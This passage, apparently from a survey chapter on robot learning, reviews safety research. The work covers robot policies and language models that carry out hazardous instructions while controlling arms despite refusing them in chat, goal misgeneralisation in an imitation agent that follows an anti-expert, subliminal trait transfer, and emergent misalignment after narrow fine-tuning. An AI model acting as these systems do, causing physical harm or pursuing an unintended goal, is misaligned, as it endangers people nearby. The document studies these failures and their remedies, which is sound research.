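The most serious tests involve instructions that the robot can carry out but shouldn't. *HazardArena* (2026) fine-tuned π0 for a real arm twice, once on safe tasks only and once with examples of refusal added. The hazardous instructions required the same kind of movement as the safe ones. In one group of tasks, for example, the robot was told to hand something to a baby (presumably a doll), and only some of the instructions were acceptable. Each condition had 100 trials.

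| Kind of task | Safe tasks only: safe and hazardous instructions completed | Refusals added: safe and hazardous instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89%, 82% | 83%, 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33%, 25% | 33%, 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37%, 33% | 55%, 0% |
| Average over all the groups tested | 46.0%, 39.6% | 47.4%, 0.4% |

Nobody had taught the robot the hazardous tasks, but it had learned to hand things over, and it used that skill almost as readily when doing so was hazardous. *HazardArena* warns that a low score on hazardous instructions can mean only that the robot tried and failed. That can't explain the last column, because success on the safe tasks held up. The examples of refusal evidently worked, at least for hazards like those in the test.

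Some language models that have learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not refuse them when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested this in five scenes. In one, the instruction was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", with a doll nearby. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests as text refused none of them in 201 trials on a real two-armed robot.

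The models don't seem to lack the relevant knowledge. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model operating an arm refused none of 15 hazardous instructions. When the researchers asked it about the same instructions before the first movement, with the same camera images, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless ones. The model also wrote notes on its reasoning at each of the 464 steps it took while operating the arm. Grasping was mentioned in 95% of these notes, and the possible harm in only three notes. Nearly all the cautious remarks were about the arm's own motion, such as raising the gripper to avoid dragging a blade.

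These models weren't copying a robot teacher, so their failure differs from π0's. π0 used a skill in situations where it was unwelcome, while the language models failed to carry over their restraint. Asking before the robot moves is an easy remedy, but after 15 trials the true refusal rate could still be as low as 80%, and a task can become dangerous after it has started.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

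A policy can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The example closest to robot learning is a simulated agent that learned routes by following a partner who knew them.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built three-dimensional worlds with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a particular order, which the computer picks at random for each attempt and doesn't reveal. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, a correct next sphere earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Going round the circuit backwards earns the same, so two of the $(n-1)!$ possible circuits through $n$ spheres are right. With five spheres, 2 of the 24 circuits are right, so guessing rarely works.

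In training, the agent has an expert partner, a program that walks the route in the correct order. The agent learns by reinforcement learning from its own score and gets no points for following the expert. It is also trained to predict where the expert is, which makes the network keep track of the expert. The expert disappears and reappears at random, so an agent that remembers the route scores higher. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the agent learns each new route within a single attempt.

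To measure how much the agent takes from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half only ($A_{\text{half}}$) and not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ for the expert's own score, their measure of *cultural transmission* is

$$\text{CT} = \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

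An agent that follows the expert perfectly but can't find the route without it gets $\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. One that follows perfectly and remembers the route gets 1. An agent that can work out the route by itself gets 0, because the expert makes no difference to its score.

In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to try different orders for itself, and it ended up scoring more than the expert. But Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so they made their main agent's worlds harder as it improved, which kept the measure between 0.75 and 0.85 during training. That agent copied so faithfully that in 1,000 trials it always went round in the expert's direction, although the other direction would have earned the same.

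Shah and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds 32 metres across with five spheres, and ran 100 randomly generated attempts with each kind of partner. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than an agent that moves at random. Visiting ten spheres earns 10 points behind the expert and $1 - 9 = -8$ behind the anti-expert, compared with 0 for standing still.

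The agent receives its latest reward as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong. An earlier paper by Bhoopchand's team, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes two similar failures. When a partner walked the right route for the first half of an attempt and a wrong one for the second, the agent kept following the partner. When a partner walked a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route alone.

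### Why training couldn't separate the two goals

The points rewarded exactly what the developers wanted, so a badly chosen reward wasn't the cause. The trouble was that two rules earned the same points in every situation that came up in training:

| Situation | In training? | "Visit the spheres in the right order" | "Repeat the partner's route" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is present and right | Yes | Right order | Right order |
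| The partner was right and has gone | Yes | Right order | Right order |
| The partner is wrong | No | Leave the partner and try other orders | Wrong order |

Making the expert disappear ruled out one simpler rule, staying close to the expert, because that fails once the expert is gone. It couldn't rule out repeating the expert's route, because that route was always right. As with repeated demonstrations, more training of the same kind couldn't have favoured one rule over the other. The rule a network learns then depends on its design, the training method and partly on chance.

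This may also be why the visible penalties didn't help. During training, an agent that lost a point had presumably strayed from the expert's route, so the best response was to follow the expert more closely, but following an anti-expert more closely makes things worse.

A learner can make this mistake without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from the choices of a user called Alice. Twice she picks the only non-stop flight, which leaves at night. Her true score for a flight is −5 for each stop, −3 if it's at night and −1 for each unit of cost. An assistant that scores night flights at +2 and each unit of cost at +1, with the same −5 for each stop, would have made the same two choices, because both depended on the number of stops. When all the flights are non-stop, this assistant favours expensive night flights, the ones Alice likes least.

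### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system can do the intended task in a new situation, or could learn to with a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal that it also fitted in training. The system need not want anything or represent a goal internally. When the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. This was an ordinary failure of skill, and the agent lost far fewer points than when it followed the anti-expert with its skills intact.

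It can be hard to know which goal a system has. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin at the far right of every level run to the far right even when the coin is somewhere else. They still collect some coins, but only because they bump into them on the way. Shah and colleagues tested this by making the coin invisible, and the agents' scores barely changed.

Real robot arms have done something similar. Xing, Luo and colleagues' robot could do both of its tasks but usually chose between them by camera position, so it comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' definition. A gripper that closes on empty air doesn't meet it, because that behaviour achieves nothing.

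None of this establishes how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues built most of their examples deliberately and say they reveal little about how often it occurs. The anti-expert case is stronger evidence because they came across it in an agent another team had trained for a different purpose.

The obvious remedy is to train in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agents go for coins anywhere. Bhoopchand and colleagues similarly hypothesise that training their agent with clumsy partners and partners with other aims would teach it whom to copy.

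### Picking up traits that have nothing to do with the task

The agent's goal was wrong, but it still concerned the route the agent was learning. Language models can also pick up traits that their training data doesn't mention.

Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how it works. Experimenters tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, which never mention cats. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues found it in another, Gemma-3-4B.

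The effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained network. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let $u$ be a small change to the shared weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number sequences respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ju$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $v = \eta J^\top J u$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

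$$u^\top v = \eta\,u^\top J^\top J u = \eta\,\|Ju\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly along with it whenever that change affects the numbers. This holds whatever the numbers are about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because $u$ no longer has the same meaning for those weights.

The calculation doesn't show how large the effect is, and it could be negligible. It also assumes that the teacher's trait came from a change in its weights, but the teachers described above got theirs from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small correction to the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the results with the GPT models.

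Betley and colleagues described the other effect, *emergent misalignment*, also in 2025. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. In this case the teacher's text does contain a fault, but the student extends it to tasks the text didn't cover.

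The damage is uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for what determines this. A model's internal response to a question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning therefore seems to build on something that was already there. They also measured how fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activity $h$ for a prompt $x$:

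$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x).$$

The shifts for the training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those for the unrelated test questions, as expected if training changed the model fairly generally and not just on the task.

If so, a different training schedule might teach the narrow task without the general change. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules but found no strong case where a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. They tested only one narrow task, so a better schedule may still exist.

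All of these experiments used language models that produce text, so they don't establish that either effect happens in a physical robot. Both effects are worth testing for in robots because many vision-language-action models start out as language models, and developers fine-tune them on narrow sets of robot recordings. One could fine-tune such a model on demonstrations of people handling cups carelessly, then see whether it also handles knives carelessly.

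Subliminal learning from a human teacher seems unlikely, because a person and a network have no weights in common. It is more plausible between robot policies. RECAP, for example, trains a policy on its own earlier attempts, so a quirk could in principle pass from an earlier version of the policy to a later one, even if nobody could see it in the recordings.

### Isn't wider generalisation what the teacher wants?

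One could reply that most of these faults are side effects of useful generalisation. A robot taught to hang up one cup is more useful if it can hang up others. Gopher's ten examples all had two unknowns, and it correctly handled sums with one or three. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent had trained only with a computer-controlled expert, yet it could follow a human. It could also learn a route from a partner whose movements were up to 30% random noise, although its training partners' movements had none. A learner that took its lessons more literally might lose these abilities along with the faults.

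The reply is right that how far a behaviour generalises is a poor test of whether something has gone wrong. The robot that handed hazardous things to a baby was generalising in the same way that makes it useful with a new cup. But the evidence suggests that developers can reduce the faults and keep the benefits. In *HazardArena*, adding refusals nearly eliminated the hazardous completions, and average success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In CoinRun, varying the position of the coin made the agents generalise more widely, and also correctly.

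Making skills generalise better won't necessarily keep a system on the intended task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the system more competent at getting the wrong thing. Similarly, if Bhoopchand's agent had been faster over rough ground, it could have kept up with a faster anti-expert and lost points sooner.

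Developers therefore have to work out which differences between training and use should change what the robot does. Some are easy to overlook because they involve something that never varied during training, such as the expert's reliability. Shah and colleagues suggest asking a person whenever rules that fit the training data call for different actions, much as de Haan and colleagues' program does. This would have caught the anti-expert if one of the rules had been "visit the spheres in the right order". But a robot that moves only when every rule calls for the same action may ask about nearly every cup.
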